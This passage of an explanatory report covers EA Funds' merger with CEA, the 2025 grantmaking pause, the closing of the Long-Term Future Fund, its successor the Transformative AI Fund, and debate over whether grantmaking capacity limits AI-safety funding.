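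They thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA, which was building its own legal and finance staff. They hoped to hire more full-time grantmakers and make applying a better experience. They admitted that grantmakers at CEA might be biased towards its interests when a competing project asked for money. They said they would consider renaming a fund if its staff or methods changed sharply, and noted in a footnote that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the most likely case.

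### Two months without payments

Because of the merger, EA Funds would pay out no new grants from 1 June to 31 July 2025. People could still apply, but applications that arrived after 9 May would not be processed until at least 1 August. The merger announcement appeared nine days before that cutoff. *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (Nicole S and calebp, 2025), a separate notice to applicants, followed on 5 May, four days before the cutoff. Someone who applied on 10 May would wait at least 83 days for processing to begin.

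Applicants could not tell what "processed" meant. One had understood from the merger announcement that managers would keep evaluating applications and that only legal checks and payments would stop, but the notice of 5 May seemed to describe a wider halt. Nicole confirmed the first reading. The applicant also asked how likely the EA Infrastructure Fund was to answer by mid-August, but Nicole could not give a probability because it depended on the managers' capacity. Another applicant had received a recommendation on 31 May and submitted the paperwork on 2 June, eight days before the deadline for payment during the pause, but still did not know when the money would come. Nicole moved that question to private messages, where other grantees in the same position could not see the answer.

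The Animal Welfare Fund, which belongs to the same platform, did not quite work as Nicole had described. Its managers kept rejecting applications during the pause but approved none, and according to the *Animal Welfare Fund* report for the second half of 2025, they resumed evaluations once the pause ended. CEA's separate programme for student and local groups avoided the confusion by telling organisers that it would keep reviewing applications and announcing decisions but would pay nothing before August.

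After the pause, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund prioritised registered charities. In a notice on its home page, EA Funds asked individuals and other organisations to allow extra time, citing "operational reasons". This most affected the people the LTFF was best known for supporting, independent researchers not backed by a charity. On the same page, EA Funds still said it usually made grants within 21 days, the target it had set in 2021.

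EA Funds does not appear to have published any response times for the LTFF since Parikh gave figures in March 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how long its last applicants waited or how much the pause added to the wait.

### Why the managers closed the fund

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure and launched a successor on 11 August 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. It made nearly a third of those grants in the year to March 2023.

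The LTFF had seemed likely to stay open. After the merger, CEA advertised for a head of the fund, and Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, was working towards full-time leadership for every fund. As late as April he counted the LTFF as one of the platform's four funds.

Parikh gave his own explanation of the decision in EA Funds' closing announcement and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of it. He wrote that he and his colleagues often felt their other work was more valuable than choosing grants. For example, Oliver Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, and several managers were advising new funders.

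In 2017 few other funders made grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building. BlueDot's Rapid Grants, for example, had by late November made more grants than the LTFF made in nine years, although much smaller ones. An earlier appeal for donations to the LTFF had been more sceptical about proposed replacements, which it said often failed quickly or turned out narrower than planned. BlueDot has lasted, but it favours people already in the AI safety community.

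Parikh's third reason was friction with CEA, the fund's host. Most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of those he was most excited about did. They went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to policy and advocacy, so they needed more legal work and put CEA's reputation at greater risk. Over time, he came to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but he did not want to make it himself. The new fund can still make such grants, and he understood that CEA was working on ways to handle them more easily.

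He also conceded that dedicated staff are much better at processing small grants, though he still preferred practitioners' judgement. A fund that mainly made small grants and wanted to keep its part-time managers was therefore poorly suited to its workload. Parikh did not mention slow decisions among his reasons, but the friction he described had already delayed some applicants by months, as when lawyers examined Igor Ivanov's request to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

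Parikh did not want to hand the LTFF's name to a new team. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that new managers should build their own reputation.

### Dividing the remaining money

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers kept roughly $2.8 million to distribute to people who had already applied and through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave the other $0.9 million or so to the successor. Parikh argued that the managers should direct most of the money because donors had trusted them in particular. They could also spend it this way without lowering their funding bar much. But a new fund with no money would have had to raise some before it could commit to any projects.

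Habryka was on both sides of this transfer, as an LTFF manager and as the head of Lightcone Commons. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution. These would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter welcomed the waiver but saw a bigger problem in the fact that, in such a small field, many grantees would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. The commenter considered this unavoidable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

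People with open applications did not have to reapply. The managers were still considering these applications for the money they had kept, and shared them with Lightcone Commons if the applicant agreed. They promised everyone an answer.

The closure also delayed some donations. Giving What We Can had split its fund for global catastrophic risks between the LTFF and a fund run by Longview, and Longview was closing that fund too. The charity said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it could not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a successor with a different team. It had approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a nuclear policy fund, was ready for an evaluation in 2026. Much of what donors gave from October onwards would therefore be held until the charity finished further evaluations in early 2027. The LTFF's successor had agreed to take part in those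 evaluations.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, led full-time by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked in venture capital. Parikh is an adviser. The fund supports technical AI safety, AI governance and a few related subjects. It has dropped biosecurity and nuclear risk except where they overlap with AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants usually fall between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Anyone can apply at any time, without an introduction.

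Lundin made fast, reliable answers one of the fund's top priorities, because applicants who cannot get money in time may start a doctorate or take a more secure job instead. But he declined to publish a target until the fund could commit to it, and told applicants to expect slower decisions in the first few months. EA Funds had for years advertised 21 days or eight weeks and often taken longer, so withholding a target is an improvement, though it leaves early applicants with no date to plan around.

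He promised to publish figures in a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports rather than by the launch announcement. The first report does not appear to have been published by early December, and no applicant seems to have said publicly how long a decision took.

The new team may not have more hours than the old one. At launch, Lundin was its only member, and the team had a vacancy for an associate who would spend more than 80 percent of the job on grants. Lundin also has to raise money, write reports and set up procedures. If he can give half his time to applications, the two of them will have about 225 hours a month. The LTFF received 75 applications a month in its last published count. At that rate, each would get about three hours, almost exactly what the LTFF's managers could spare in early 2023. Even if Lundin spent all his time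 on evaluation, each would get only about four hours.

The timing of those hours changes more. The LTFF's managers had no boss at the fund, whereas Lundin works for CEA and is there on ordinary weekdays to notice when a referee has not replied. EA Funds was also hiring someone to run operations across all its funds, which should help with delays after evaluation.

The full-time team may run short of money before it runs short of time. Its seed grant of about $1 million would have covered less than six weeks of the LTFF's spending at the rate of the year to March 2023. Lundin was trying to raise much more. If he can't, he will have to refuse good projects or keep them waiting, as the LTFF did in summer 2023.

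Full-time posts can also stay empty. The Centre for Effective Altruism set a deadline of 23 April 2026 for expressions of interest in one such post, *Head of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* later listed the same post with a deadline of 11 August, so the first search had probably not filled it.

### What full-time staff changed at the Animal Welfare Fund

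Lundin's model was the Animal Welfare Fund, which had made the same change two years earlier. In *Animal Welfare Fund*, their report on the period to March 2024, Zhang, Greig and colleagues explained that the fund had always been run by part-time managers, who had set aside public reports to leave more time for evaluation. Karolina Sarek became its first full-time chair in August 2024. The fund had 1.3 full-time equivalents in late 2024 and 3.5 from May 2025, after it hired two full-time managers.

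| Period | Applications a month | Grants approved a month | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to March 2024, part-time managers | 30 | 4.8 | $64,000 |
| January to October 2024, full-time chair from August | 39 | 5.1 | $73,000 |
| April to June 2025, 3.5 FTE from May | 39 | 4.3 | $104,000 |
| July to December 2025, 3.5 FTE | 22 | 3.5 | $118,000 |

After it hired, the fund approved slightly fewer and larger grants, though the pause explains part of the drop in 2025. Sarek's team used the extra time to resume regular reports, write a three-year strategy and introduce standard templates for evaluation, most of which require an estimate of cost-effectiveness and a forecast of the result. Applicants now propose measurable goals, and managers decide in advance what would count as success. The fund raised $10 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Lundin credited its progress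 mainly to Sarek's move to full-time work and the people she hired.

None of this shows whether applicants got answers sooner, because the fund's reports don't include response times. The reports also don't show whether the fund's grant decisions improved. When a reader asked in 2024 for annual reports on how past grants had turned out, Sarek replied that the fund, with 1.3 full-time equivalents, had little capacity to produce them.

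The comparison also makes full-time staffing look better than it is because the Animal Welfare Fund has a lighter workload. At 39 applications a month, its 3.5 full-time people have about 16 hours for each application. The LTFF would have needed eight full-time people to spend that much time on each application in early 2023. The Animal Welfare Fund can also reject most applications quickly. In the second quarter of 2025 it desk-rejected 91 of 117, and about 95 percent of its desk rejections are plainly outside its scope, such as requests from animal shelters. A reader suggested putting a question about scope at the start of the form. That would save applicants some effort, but if each of these rejections takes five minutes, it would save the managers only about seven hours a quarter.

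Hiring evaluators did little to improve the last stage, payment, either. In the second half of 2025, the fund approved $2.48 million for 21 projects but paid only 11 of them, a total of $944,428. Some of the other ten may have been approved too late in the year to be paid, and the merger had disrupted the system. Still, an approved applicant who has not been paid is in much the same position as one waiting for a decision.

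Coefficient Giving has far more salaried staff, but they still have to choose which applications to spend time on, and one way it limits the work is by making large grants. After its first call for proposals on careers, it reported that the number and quality of applications had surprised its staff and led them to fund far more than planned. They gave about $13 million to 28 organisations, an average of about $460,000 each. Lundin thinks that funders working at such a scale can rarely evaluate small grants or reply within weeks. This fits Bergal's report in 2023 that many of her colleagues there were extremely short of time.

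### Is grantmaking capacity the bottleneck?

By the summer of 2026, AI company employees were expected to give away billions of dollars, and many people in AI safety were calling for more "grantmaking capacity" to handle it. In an essay on American philanthropy that Lundin cites, Nan Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, much of it initially meant to help the transition to advanced AI go well. Ransohoff argues that at that scale, good giving opportunities become scarcer than funding.

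Parikh worried less about how many hours evaluators had than about the field missing important ideas. A larger staff would not fix that problem if it read the same kinds of proposals.

Habryka's rough figures from 2023 suggest that how much evaluators' hours matter depends on the size of the grants. The LTFF made about 170 grants a year per full-time equivalent, at an average of $35,000. At that rate, it would take about 170 full-time people to give away $1 billion a year. Open Philanthropy's staff made about 50 grants each a year, but Linchuan Zhang guessed that these were 10 to 20 times larger, in which case 30 to 60 people could give away the same amount. Finding 60 good grantmakers is hard, but 60 is a small number for $1 billion, and most of the difficulty would lie in knowing where such large grants should go. Parikh is therefore probably right about large grants, but the hours matter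 a great deal for small ones, as he accepted.

Lundin argues for the new fund because he thinks the field has too few organisations able to absorb large grants, and most organisations begin with small ones. Training programmes produce plenty of capable people, but few of them start anything, partly because a founder has to give up a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first $25,000 that arrives quickly and predictably would make this less risky, so more people would probably try. Ransohoff expects the next 12 to 18 months to matter most, since organisations take time to grow.

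If that is right, slow decisions on small grants today reduce the number of organisations that can use large grants in a few years. Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors backed early, is the kind of case Lundin has in mind. But faster evaluators would help only those potential founders who hold back because funding is slow or uncertain, and nobody has shown how many of them there are, or how many others lack a good idea or do not want to run an organisation.
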